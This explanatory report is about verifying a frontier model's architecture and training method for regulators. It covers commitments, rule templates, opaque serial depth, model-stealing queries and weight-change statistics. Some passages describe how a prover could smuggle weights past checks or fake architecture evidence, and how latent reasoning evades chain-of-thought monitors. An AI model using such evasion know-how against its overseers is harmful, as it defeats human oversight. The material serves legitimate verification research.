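# Verifying which architecture and training method a frontier AI training run used

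## What has to be verified about a training run?

Verification of AI training means checking, from outside a developer's organisation, how that developer built a model. Many proposals focus on verifying quantities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), for example, examines how one state could confirm that another is keeping within a cap on the computing power used in a training run. A rule may also allow developers to build frontier models, the most capable of their day, only with certain architectures and training methods. A regulator, an auditor or a rival state that has signed the same treaty would then need a way to tell whether a given run complied. Scher and Thiergart define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that gives one party greater confidence in another's compliance, typically by detecting violations, so a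 mechanism does not have to prove compliance.

### From one training step to a whole run

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input. The input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The output is a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of small steps.

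Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of text through the model and compute the loss, a number that measures how bad the predictions were. With next-token loss, every token in the batch contributes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 0.25, that token contributes 1.39; at a probability of 0.5, it would contribute 0.69. The chips then run a backward pass, working back through the layers to compute the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change as each weight changes. Finally, the optimiser updates the weights. The simplest optimiser multiplies each weight's entry in the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from that weight. The optimisers in common use also store running averages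 of earlier gradients, so the next update depends on these averages as well as on the weights.

A run repeats the step many times. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for any one token, whose first stage of training used 33 trillion tokens. If each batch held 50 million tokens (a round figure for illustration), that stage would take 660,000 steps.

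*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for engineers, briefly describes the training stages that frontier models largely share. Pre-training applies next-token loss to an enormous body of raw text. Supervised fine-tuning applies a similar loss to a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and the optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a sum is right. Many models now produce a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought or reasoning text, before they answer.

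Developers save checkpoints during training. At two bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a 1.6-trillion-weight model takes up 3.2 terabytes, not including the optimiser's state. That state can affect the result of later training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning its model, and the best one loaded the optimiser state left over from pre-training. Someone who wanted to repeat that fine-tuning would need the saved optimiser state as well as the weights.

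That model is small by frontier standards, but its pre-training still occupied 128 Huawei accelerators for about 28 days. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use "large-scale" only for thousands of high-end chips working over several months, and note that frontier development was already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025. On such a cluster, each chip handles part of the model or part of the batch in every training step, and the chips continually exchange partial results.

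### Architecture and training method

Architecture is the structure of the computation a model performs: its layers, how they connect, and what state passes from one step to the next. Training method is the procedure that sets the model's weights: the objective or reward, the optimiser, the kind of data, and the order of the training phases.

DeepSeek's model illustrates both. Its architecture is a transformer, the design behind most large language models, in which an operation called attention lets each token draw on the tokens before it. Some of its layers are "mixture-of-experts" layers, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and its attention layers compress what they store so the model can handle a million tokens at once. The training method includes an optimiser called Muon and an unusual last phase. In that phase, DeepSeek used fine-tuning and reinforcement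 learning to make separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then merged their abilities into a single model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others.

A verifier can infer much of a model's architecture from its finished weights, because layers that are connected differently need arrays of different sizes. But two runs that used different rewards can produce arrays of exactly the same sizes, so verifying the training method requires information about the run's history.

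A single design choice can involve both the architecture and the training method. For example, DeepSeek's model has extra modules that predict several tokens ahead. The modules are part of the architecture, but the term they add to the loss is part of the training method.

### An example rule

The following rule is invented. It provides a fixed target against which to test each method of verification.

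- (A) The model is a decoder-only transformer.
- (B) Between output tokens, reasoning passes only through text and the attention cache.
- (C) Pre-training uses next-token loss.
- (D) Reinforcement learning never rewards or penalises the reasoning text.
- (E) No training data come from undeclared models.

A decoder-only transformer produces text from left to right, and each token depends only on earlier ones. Its attention cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so the model doesn't have to recompute them.

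A regulator might want clause A because people have built and tested most tools for testing and monitoring models on this design, and those tools might not work on another. Clause B keeps the reasoning in a form that people can read. The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the intermediate steps are continuous states, lists of numbers with no words attached. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) calls it unclear whether indirect ways of inspecting those states recover what a monitor gets from explicit text. Clause C requires the first stage to train the model to predict existing text, so that training towards a goal happens later, in phases the regulator can examine separately. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) raises the concern behind clause D, that training that directly shapes the reasoning text might make it a less faithful account of how the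 model reaches its decisions. Without clause E, a developer could build a forbidden model in secret and distill its abilities into one that looks compliant.

Some real training recipes are hard to classify under these clauses. On a strict reading, DeepSeek's look-ahead term breaks clause C. In DeepSeek's distillation phase, the student model generates the text and the teachers supply target probabilities for it. Whether that makes the teachers a source of "training data" under clause E depends on how the clause is drafted. Clause E can also cover model use that a developer's own accounts omit. *It's All Training* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to make training sets for the auxiliary models in its synthetic-data project but left those calls out of its tally of chip-hours, so a verifier who looked only at the tally would not learn that another company's model had shaped the data.

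### Prover, verifier and declaration

Baker and colleagues borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover is the party that must show it complied, usually a company or the government answerable for it. The verifier is the party that checks, and may be a regulator, another state or an international body. Checking starts from a declaration, which is the prover's own statement of what it ran. In their scheme, the declaration covers model weights, training code and data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also distinguish a training plan, which a verifier can examine before training begins, from a training transcript, which is recorded during the run. The plan lists the data, algorithms and settings, including the starting weights or the source of randomness for them.

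The declaration can't be taken on trust because the prover may lie. Scher and Thiergart point out that some parties may see a strategic advantage in breaking an agreement, and a well-resourced state could put a great deal of work into a false account. Legal duties to document a model make lying riskier but don't ensure that the documents are true.

A declaration can also be sincere and wrong. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning text of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) also reports errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes for that model. If Anthropic had declared compliance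 with clause D before it found the mistake, it would have made a false declaration without lying. A check that relies on catching guilty behaviour would miss such a mistake.

Training reports can also leave out some runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives chip-hours for each stage of the released model's training and states that the figures exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. This is reasonable in a technical report, but it would leave a gap under clause E, because a discarded run can produce a model, and that model can produce data.

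The verifier cannot solve these problems by demanding to see everything. Harack and colleagues observe that the algorithm code may be the most sensitive item in the declaration, because it contains many of the prover's discoveries. Much of the technical work on verification is therefore about how to check a claim while revealing as little else as possible.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Nearly all of that work uses a tool for locking the prover's records before the verifier asks its questions. Otherwise the prover could rewrite the records to fit the questions. Locking them early is useful even if the verifier sees them only later or never sees most of them.

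A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, which is 64 characters long in a common version. The same file always gives the same hash, a file that differs by one bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same hash. The prover commits to a file by publishing its hash. If the prover later reveals the file, anyone can confirm that it is the same one. If an outsider might guess the content, the prover mixes in a long random number before hashing, so that the outsider cannot test guesses against the published hash.

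A run produces many files, and a Merkle tree commits to all of them with one string. Take four checkpoints, C1 to C4, and write H for the hash function:

```
h1 = H(C1)   h2 = H(C2)   h3 = H(C3)   h4 = H(C4)
h12 = H(h1, h2)           h34 = H(h3, h4)
root = H(h12, h34)
```

The prover publishes only the root. Months later, the verifier asks for C3. The prover hands over C3, h4 and h12, and the verifier uses them to compute h3, then h34, then the root, which should match the published one. C1, C2 and C4 stay private. With about a million files, the prover has to supply only 20 extra hashes for each file it reveals.

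A matching root shows that the prover has not altered C3 since it published the commitment. It does not show where C3 came from, because a prover could also commit to four files of random numbers. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working prototype for simple classification and regression models, in which the training platform itself records the hashes and a verifier later compares them with the files it receives. The verifier then has to trust the platform.

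Commitments are stronger evidence when the verifier chooses at random which records to open. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes hashing all the traffic that enters or leaves a data centre, and gives a formula for the chance of catching false records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, that is 96%, however many records there are. But if only one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks find a false record about once in 300 attempts. Sampling therefore cannot fully verify the "never" and "no" in clauses D and E.

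### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims, which together imply compliance:

- Declared models and outputs came about as the prover claims (subgoal 1A).
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires (1B).
- The prover has accounted for the use of its known data centres (2A).
- No hidden data centres exist, and no large scattered collections of chips, that could serve for violations (2B).

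In the framework, "code" chiefly means the algorithms used in training, including model architectures, optimisation algorithms and hyperparameter values such as the learning rate. A rule about permitted designs therefore fits the framework directly. For the example rule, subgoal 1B is to check whether the declared run satisfies clauses A to E, and subgoal 1A is to check whether that run produced these weights. A prover could pass 1B with a compliant training script that it never used. Clause E depends on all four subgoals, because an undeclared model may have been trained during unrecorded hours in a known data centre or at a site unknown to the verifier.

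The framework also gives a way to judge a whole inspection regime. A rational cheater will pursue whichever subgoal is least likely to be detected, so the regime's overall chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. For example, excellent checks on declared runs add little if the prover can train elsewhere unobserved.

The framework covers only large-scale use of chips, which limits how far it applies to training methods. In Baker and colleagues' example, a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data would be in scope, but one covering 100% might not be, because a developer could break it with very little computing. Some phases of training also use little computing. In the chip-hours that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* reports, the reinforcement-learning run behind the released model took 763 of roughly 53,000, or about 1.4%. Frontier developers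 may spend a far larger share on reinforcement learning, but a violation of clause D still need not use much computing.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) names architecture and training procedure among the properties a developer might have to prove to a regulator. It lists how to verify both as an open question, in a passage about verifiers who have full access to the model. Researchers have since made progress. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to certify training runs by combining quick behavioural fingerprints with occasional demands to replay part of the run. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models of 100 million to 2 billion weights, and DeepSeek's model has 800 times as many weights as the largest of these. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) considers a related approach,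 in which a verifier checks the repeatable parts of the pipeline by hash and relies on attestation for the training step itself. It judges this approach promising but not yet available at the scale of frontier runs.

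## Can a permitted design be written as a rule that code can be checked against?

A verifier can only check a run against a written rule. The example rule uses words such as "transformer" and "attention cache", which engineers apply loosely, so two honest inspectors could read the same code and disagree about whether it complies. A regulator could make the rule more exact by listing the hashes of approved code, describing one training step in a form that a machine can compare with the declared code, or stating a property that every program must have. These options differ most in how they treat harmless changes to the code.

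### Hashes, templates and properties

With a list of hashes, the regulator reviews a code base once, and a declared run passes if its files match, which takes no judgement to check. But any edit changes the hash, even a spelling correction in a comment, so every edit needs a new approval. The list also has to cover the settings files, because the same code can build different architectures from different settings. If the reviewer missed an error like the one that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning text to the training signal, every run using the approved code would contain the error and still pass.

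Scher and Thiergart describe two ways for chips to enforce approvals of this kind. In "workload approval", a verifier signs each job in advance, and the chips will not run a job without a valid signature. In 2025 they rated this as medium feasibility and two to five years away, and warned that the verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. The other option uses firmware to restrict chips to approved functions, such as allowing training only on models that an international authority has approved. They leave open whether the authority should list what it allows or what it forbids, but either list would still need a definition of "a model".

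A template describes the shape of a training step and leaves the details to the developer. Baker and colleagues give a slightly simplified one:

```
g_i     = ∇_W L( f_{W_i}(X_i) )
W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, ..., g_i)
```

Here W_i stands for the weights at step i, X_i for the batch of data, f for the forward pass, L for the loss, g_i for the gradient and u for the update rule. The suggested limit on u is fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. Plain gradient descent and the common optimisers that average earlier gradients all fit the template, so a developer can switch between them or rewrite the functions without a new approval. Some common practices don't fit, such as weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction of itself at every step. In its usual form, weight decay makes the update depend on W_i as well as on the gradients, so the regulator would have to widen the template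 to allow it. To express the example rule, the regulator would also have to constrain f (for clauses A and B) and set L to next-token loss (for clause C).

A rule that requires the design to have a certain property leaves the developer the most freedom. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose measuring how long a chain of hidden computation a model can run before the result has to appear as readable text. A rule could limit that length. Their definition ignores changes that don't materially alter the model's outputs, such as adding numbers in a different order or rounding them differently.

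| Change by the developer | List of hashes | Training-step template | Limit on hidden computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits a comment | Fails until re-approval | Passes | Passes |
| Adds numbers in another order, for speed | Fails until re-approval | Passes if the check tolerates rounding | Passes |
| Introduces weight decay | Fails until re-approval | Fails until the regulator widens it | Passes |
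| Feeds hidden states back in as input | Fails | Passes unless the rule also constrains f | Fails if the loop is long enough |

### Why names do not define architectures

One model can be both a "transformer" and a "recurrent network", which carries a state forward and updates it at each token. A regulator therefore can't avoid this work by permitting transformers and forbidding recurrent networks.

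In an attention layer, each token t produces three lists of numbers: a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t. The layer's output is a weighted average of the values so far, and the weight on token i depends on how well its key matches the current query. The standard version, softmax attention, computes the weight from an exponential of the product of q_t and k_i. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with φ(q_t)ᵀφ(k_i), where φ is a fixed function applied to each list. Leaving aside the division that makes the weights sum to one, the output is:

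```
o_t = Σ_{i≤t} φ(q_t)ᵀ φ(k_i) v_iᵀ
```

The factor φ(q_t)ᵀ is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

```
o_t = φ(q_t)ᵀ S_t,   where   S_t = S_{t-1} + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ   and   S_0 = 0
```

The first formula is attention over all earlier tokens, and the second is a recurrent network with state S_t. Suppose each list has a single entry and φ(q) is 4. The two tokens so far have φ(k) of 2 and 1, and values of 3 and 5. The attention formula gives 4×2×3 + 4×1×5 = 44. The recurrent formula updates S from 6 to 11 and also gives 4×11 = 44. The omitted division can be computed the same way by keeping a second running total, z_t = z_{t-1} + φ(k_t).

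This design is called linear attention, and developers use both forms. The attention form lets chips process a whole training text in parallel, while the recurrent form lets the model generate text with little compute. An inspector who read the training code might therefore report a transformer, and one who read the code that serves the model to users might report a recurrent network.

The literature uses the names just as flexibly. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention layer can be viewed as a recurrent layer, and defines a "hybrid Transformer" that contains such layers. *Transformer Based Linear Attention with Optimized GPU Kernel Implementation* (2025) treats the recurrent form as one of two general ways to compute linear attention. Even softmax attention fits the recurrent formula in theory, according to Katharopoulos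 and colleagues, although φ would need infinitely many entries. So a ban on recurrent networks could cover every decoder-only transformer or almost none, depending on how the reader defines "recurrent".

### Stating the rule in terms of carried state

Clause A has this problem because it relies on the word "transformer", and clause B because it allows reasoning to pass through "the attention cache". An ordinary cache keeps the key and value of every earlier token. If each has 128 entries, the cache grows by 256 numbers per token for each attention head (one of several attention calculations a layer runs in parallel). In linear attention, S_t and z_t hold 128² + 128 = 16,512 numbers per head, however long the text is. Clause B doesn't specify whether that fixed-size summary counts as a cache.

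Clause B also has a more serious loophole. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. Sheffield and colleagues discuss a variant in which these passes share one attention cache, so the first pass on a new token can read what the last pass stored for the previous one. Hidden reasoning can then continue from token to token through a channel that clause B expressly allows.

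A better clause would specify what state the model carries forward, which layers may read it, and how much step-by-step computation can build up in it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, supply a measure for the last of these. They treat a computation as a graph of simple operations, mark the points that a person can read, and define opaque serial depth as the longest unavoidable chain of operations between marked points. Adding n numbers in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds, so a sum contributes little depth even when it has a great many terms. For a model with L layers, width w and T tokens, depth grows roughly as follows:

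| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with readable reasoning text | L × (log T + log w) |
| Classic recurrent network | (L + T) × log w |
| Latent reasoning for R steps | R × L × (log T + log w) |
| Stored memories made of hidden states | No limit set by L, T or w |

This measure distinguishes between designs that are all called "recurrent". A classic recurrent network transforms its state at every token, and each transformation has to wait for the one before. The state in linear attention is a plain sum, so a computer can add its terms in pairs. For similar reasons, Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase in depth for Mamba and DeltaNet, two newer designs that usually run recurrently but also have a parallel form.

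A standard transformer with L layers, width w and a context of T tokens has an estimated depth of about L × (4 log₂ w + log₂ T + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of about a million tokens would have a depth of 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. If it reasoned through 1,000 latent steps instead of text, its depth would be 5.34 million. None of the open-weight reasoning models examined has a depth above 17,000, so a legal limit could be set above their depths and still be far below that of the latent-reasoning model. Clause B could then read: "No chain of more than 20,000 operations may run without passing through readable text."

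The hardest part of that sentence is "readable". *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured depth depends on it. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts a block of text and refines it over as many as 48 steps. If its intermediate states count as interpretable, its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma model. If they don't, its depth is up to about 48 times as large. Sheffield and colleagues therefore define readable points by how the model is trained. The model must have learned in pre-training to produce human-understandable output at those points, and no gradient may flow back through them. Later training must not add new symbols or teach the model to use the old ones as a code for some other kind of data. An inspector can judge all this before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and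 the planned deployment.

These conditions still require judgement on novel designs. Sheffield and colleagues consider a more mechanical rule, under which any point where the model emits only a few bits at a time would qualify. This rule would allow "abstract" reasoning in invented symbols that no person can read. It would also need to guard against designs in which one step computes and stores thousands of bits, and later steps release them a few at a time.

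The measure assigns a high depth to DeepSeek-V4-Pro because of long sequences of operations that need very little computing, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in their definition. It also excludes ordinary reinforcement learning by design, including training that rewards or penalises the reasoning text. A limit on depth could replace clause B and part of clause A, but clause D would need a separate test.

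Recent policy proposals do not define permitted designs this precisely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and gives transformers and mixture-of-experts models as standard examples. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to report opaque serial depth, with outside verification, and to publish their own criteria for worrying architectures, but it does not list approved ones. A contributor to the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning) argues for combining an architecture rule with tests of how well overseers can monitor the model, because the tests alone would overestimate safety.

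A claim about a model's architecture can be easier to check if it gives a number and not just a label. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm that followed a press report of a new architecture that could make the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra model harder to monitor. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An outsider could in principle check that claim, whereas arguing over whether Astra is "recurrent" would settle little.

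### Rice's theorem and restricted languages

Even a perfectly worded property cannot always be checked. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a training script ever makes a forbidden update to the weights. For any program P, one could write a script that runs P and then makes the forbidden update. That script breaks the rule exactly when P eventually finishes, so the checker could also be used to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs, so no such checker can exist.

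Under the theorem, a checker can still classify many ordinary scripts correctly and reject any script it cannot classify. A regulator can therefore require developers to write the relevant code in a restricted language in which the checker always reaches an answer. A computation graph of bounded depth is one such language. It lists every operation, fixes the size of every array in advance and contains no open-ended loops. The checker can follow the arrows in the graph to find out whether a hidden state from the last layer can reach the first layer at the next token.

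Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a depth calculator that works this way. It starts from the list of operations that JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, extracts from a model's Python code. About 75 kinds of operation were enough to cover Google's Gemma 3 models. The calculator takes a few seconds, and its answers are around 28% higher than careful calculations by hand. The true minimum depth is probably intractable to compute, because it is the minimum over every circuit that gives the same outputs. The calculator instead gives an upper bound, which is enough to show compliance with a maximum depth, because a model complies if any equivalent circuit is under the limit. A result over the limit is weaker evidence, because a shallower circuit may exist.

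The restriction also excludes legitimate code. A loop that runs until some test succeeds needs a fixed maximum, and the check has to assume the model reaches it. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, but a bounded graph has to allow for 48. If a developer invents a new operation, someone has to write a rule for it before the calculator can handle it. Reinforcement learning also fits poorly, because the model may call web browsers, compilers and other outside programs while it attempts a task. A graph can describe the weight update that follows, but it leaves out much of what determined the reward.

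### Code and data built to deceive

A prover may write code that has the right form but does something else. Baker and colleagues give the example of "training" code that overwrites the weights with values computed elsewhere and hidden in the data file. They list possible defences in their appendix on data and code validation.

Their main proposal for code is to enforce the template. The verifier splits the program into a forward pass and loss, a backward pass and an update rule, runs each in isolation, and controls what passes between them. It can also substitute its own backward pass, which it knows is correct. The prover then has no direct way to overwrite the weights.

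A prover who can choose f and L freely can still bring in weights from elsewhere indirectly. If the forward pass returns the weights W themselves, the batch encodes a target W*, and the loss is ½‖W − W*‖², then the gradient is W − W*. One step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then gives W − (W − W*) = W*, which satisfies the template exactly even though W* came from outside the training run. Baker and colleagues accept that a prover could try to hide an attack inside the form of gradient descent, but they argue that the template lets the verifier concentrate its other checks on the forward pass and loss.

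Other checks include formal verification, which means proving mathematically that code behaves in a certain way, and inspection by a capable AI model. Formal verification may severely restrict how engineers write code. The inspecting model needs protection, since the prover might try to steal its weights.

For data, they suggest four checks:

- comparing statistics, such as how often each token occurs, with those of normal data;
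- tracing a random sample to its source, such as a position in a public dataset or the program that generated it;
- measuring how well an existing model predicts the data;
- having an AI model look for suspicious content.

Unusual statistics can have an innocent cause, such as a less common language or a new kind of synthetic data. Tracing them to their source is most relevant to clause E, but a prover could plant a message in a public dataset and later cite that dataset as an innocent source. The verifier could accept only old datasets, though this would somewhat reduce the model's performance. If the source is a program that generates synthetic data, the verifier has to audit that program as well.

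The verifier has one advantage over someone looking for hidden flaws in ordinary software, because it only needs to know whether the code misbehaved on the inputs of this particular run. A flaw that no input triggered doesn't matter. The verifier could also keep the programs and examine them again when methods improve, which might deter a prover who can defeat today's tests. Even so, Baker and colleagues say that validation cannot meet any of their subgoals on its own, and they list tests for deceptive code and data among the open research problems.

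### From source code to running code

All these checks examine what a developer wrote, but the chips run machine code that a compiler produces from it. The compiler merges and reorders operations and chooses kernels, which are small programs tuned for a particular chip. A different compiler version can produce different machine code from the same source, and a tampered compiler can add behaviour that isn't in the source. The calculator of Brown-Cohen and colleagues reads the program before this final translation, so it measures the computation the developer requested.

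Code that is easy to check is often slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that provers could submit two versions, one written for inspection and one that ran at full speed, so that the verifier can test whether their outputs are sufficiently similar. The fast version could still behave differently on inputs that the verifier doesn't try. They consider it an unsolved problem to establish what code a chip is running when the prover may have obfuscated it, even if the verifier has access to the kernels and the chip's memory.

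The volume of code makes this harder. AI models now write most of the code at the leading developers, so the prover's own engineers may not have read all of it, and a code base can change faster than a regulator can approve new hashes. AI inspectors can keep up with the code, but then the verdict depends on how hard they are to fool. A template reduces the amount of code that needs close reading. If the verifier supplies the surrounding pipeline, the prover writes only the forward pass, the loss and an update rule of a few pages for a training step.

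## What does a finished model reveal about how it was built?

A verifier that doubts the declared code can examine the finished model, and how much it learns depends on its access. With the weights and the inference code (the program that uses the weights to produce text), it can read most of the architecture directly. With the weights alone, it has to work out some of the connections by trial and error. If it can only send the model text and get replies, as customers of paid services do, it can estimate a few sizes.

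### Reading the architecture from a weight file

Many developers publish weights in a format called safetensors. As Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) explain in *modelDNA*, each file starts with a header that lists the name, shape, number type and position of every array. A few kilobytes are therefore enough to see the layout. For a small transformer with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the header might list:

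```
embedding                32,000 × 512
in each of 8 layers:
  attention query           512 × 512
  attention key             128 × 512
  attention value           128 × 512
  attention output          512 × 512
  feed-forward gate       1,792 × 512
  feed-forward up         1,792 × 512
  feed-forward down         512 × 1,792
  two norms                 512 each
final norm                  512
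output layer             32,000 × 512
```

The number 512 is the model's width, or hidden dimension, so each token passes through the layers as a list of 512 numbers. The key and value arrays each have a quarter as many rows as the query array, so every four query heads share one key-value head. The feed-forward arrays process each token separately, and the norms rescale the numbers. These shapes add up to 60,039,680 weights, or about 120 megabytes at two bytes each, and the developer would need to explain a larger file.

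A mixture-of-experts version would have several copies of the three feed-forward arrays in each layer, plus a small array called the router with one row per expert. A verifier could therefore count the experts in the weight file, but not see how many each token uses, because that number is a setting in the code. For example, the model card for Upstage's *Solar Open 2 250B*, a current Korean model, lists one shared expert and 320 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. A verifier could not confirm the eight from the weights.

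Recurrence can be harder to spot. A classic recurrent layer needs a square array, here 512 × 512, to transform the previous state. But linear attention can use the same four arrays as softmax attention, because the function φ that distinguishes it may have no weights. A looped transformer stores its layers once, however many times it runs them. A latent-reasoning model can feed its last hidden state back in as the next input without any new array, because both are lists of 512 numbers. The header above could therefore belong to a model that complies with clause B or one that breaks it.

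The verifier can resolve these cases by tracing which states the inference code passes from one step to the next. It can also run the code with the weights to check that they belong together. Weights trained for linear attention, for instance, would usually produce nonsense under softmax attention. Sensible output shows that the supplied code is one way to run the model, but doesn't rule out others. A developer could train a looped model to work with one to thirty passes, then give the verifier code that makes only one.

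Without the code, more remains ambiguous. The 512 query rows could be eight heads of 64 or four heads of 128. The shapes also don't determine the activation function, some methods of encoding word order, or whether a token may attend to later ones. A verifier can try the plausible combinations and see which gives good predictions. It shouldn't rely on the array names, because the developer chooses them. It also can't see modules that the developer deleted after training, such as DeepSeek's look-ahead modules, which matter for clause C but aren't needed to generate text.

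### What queries can recover

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered the width of several OpenAI models from the outside. The method uses the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In the small model above, this layer computes 32,000 scores from only 512 numbers, so the lists of scores vary in at most 512 independent directions, however many prompts an outsider sends. The outsider collects more than 512 lists, stacks them in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the data vary in each direction. The values drop sharply after the 512th, which shows that the model's width is 512.

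The interfaces of the time returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but customers could raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues did this repeatedly to reconstruct the full lists of probabilities. They found a width of 1,024 for the model ada at a cost of $1, and 2,048 for babbage at $2. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were exactly right but asked them not to publish those for GPT-3.5.

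OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now give only the probability of the token the model actually produced. The paper's attack, NightVision, works within that limit by sampling replies to odd prompts until enough of the same tokens have appeared under many of them, which again gives a matrix to analyse. It also times the replies to long prompts, because attention's computing time grows roughly with the number of layers, the width and the square of the prompt's length.

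In tests on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion weights, estimates of width were off by 23% on average. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the errors in depth and total size averaged about 53%. The median attack used around 400 billion tokens, which would cost $400,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens.

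Other methods estimate a model's size from what it has memorized. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates size from a model's answers to 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity, though the estimate may be off by a factor of about three in either direction. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) derives lower bounds on size from how well a model continues well-known texts.

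None of these quantities appears in the example rule. NightVision also takes for granted much of what a verifier would need to establish for clause A, because its size formula assumes a transformer in the style of Meta's Llama models, and Ellis and colleagues have not studied hybrid designs. A provider could also falsify the evidence. Carlini and colleagues made a model of width 768 look as if its width were 1,024 by adding extra columns to the output layer and feeding them random noise.

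### Traces of the training method

The finished weights contain only the sum of all the changes made in training. If one phase raises a weight by 0.003 and the next lowers it by 0.001, the weight ends up the same as if a single phase had raised it by 0.002. Different methods can also produce the same change. If a model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest reinforcement-learning update points in the same direction as a supervised fine-tuning update that uses next-token loss on the right answers alone.

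Several studies have nevertheless found differences between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after each training phase, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of the weights were unchanged.

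Further comparisons undermine the simple test that these figures suggest. The comparisons include direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The study classes this method as reinforcement learning.

| Method | Training text | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Unlike the model's own output | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% |
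| Supervised fine-tuning | The model's own answers, filtered | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% |
| Preference optimisation | Unlike the model's own output | Zephyr 7B | about 7% |
| Preference optimisation | Close to the model's own output | Llama 3.1 8B | 81.4% |

The number of unchanged weights therefore depends mainly on the training text and much less on the training method. A model needs little adjustment to learn from text to which it already assigns high probability, and reinforcement learning usually trains on such text because the model has just generated it.

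Later work reports similar contrasts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method and found a substantially smaller total change after reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to act as agents. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning also disturbs the dominant directions of the weight matrices less. But other statistics don't distinguish the methods. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same two structural changes after both.

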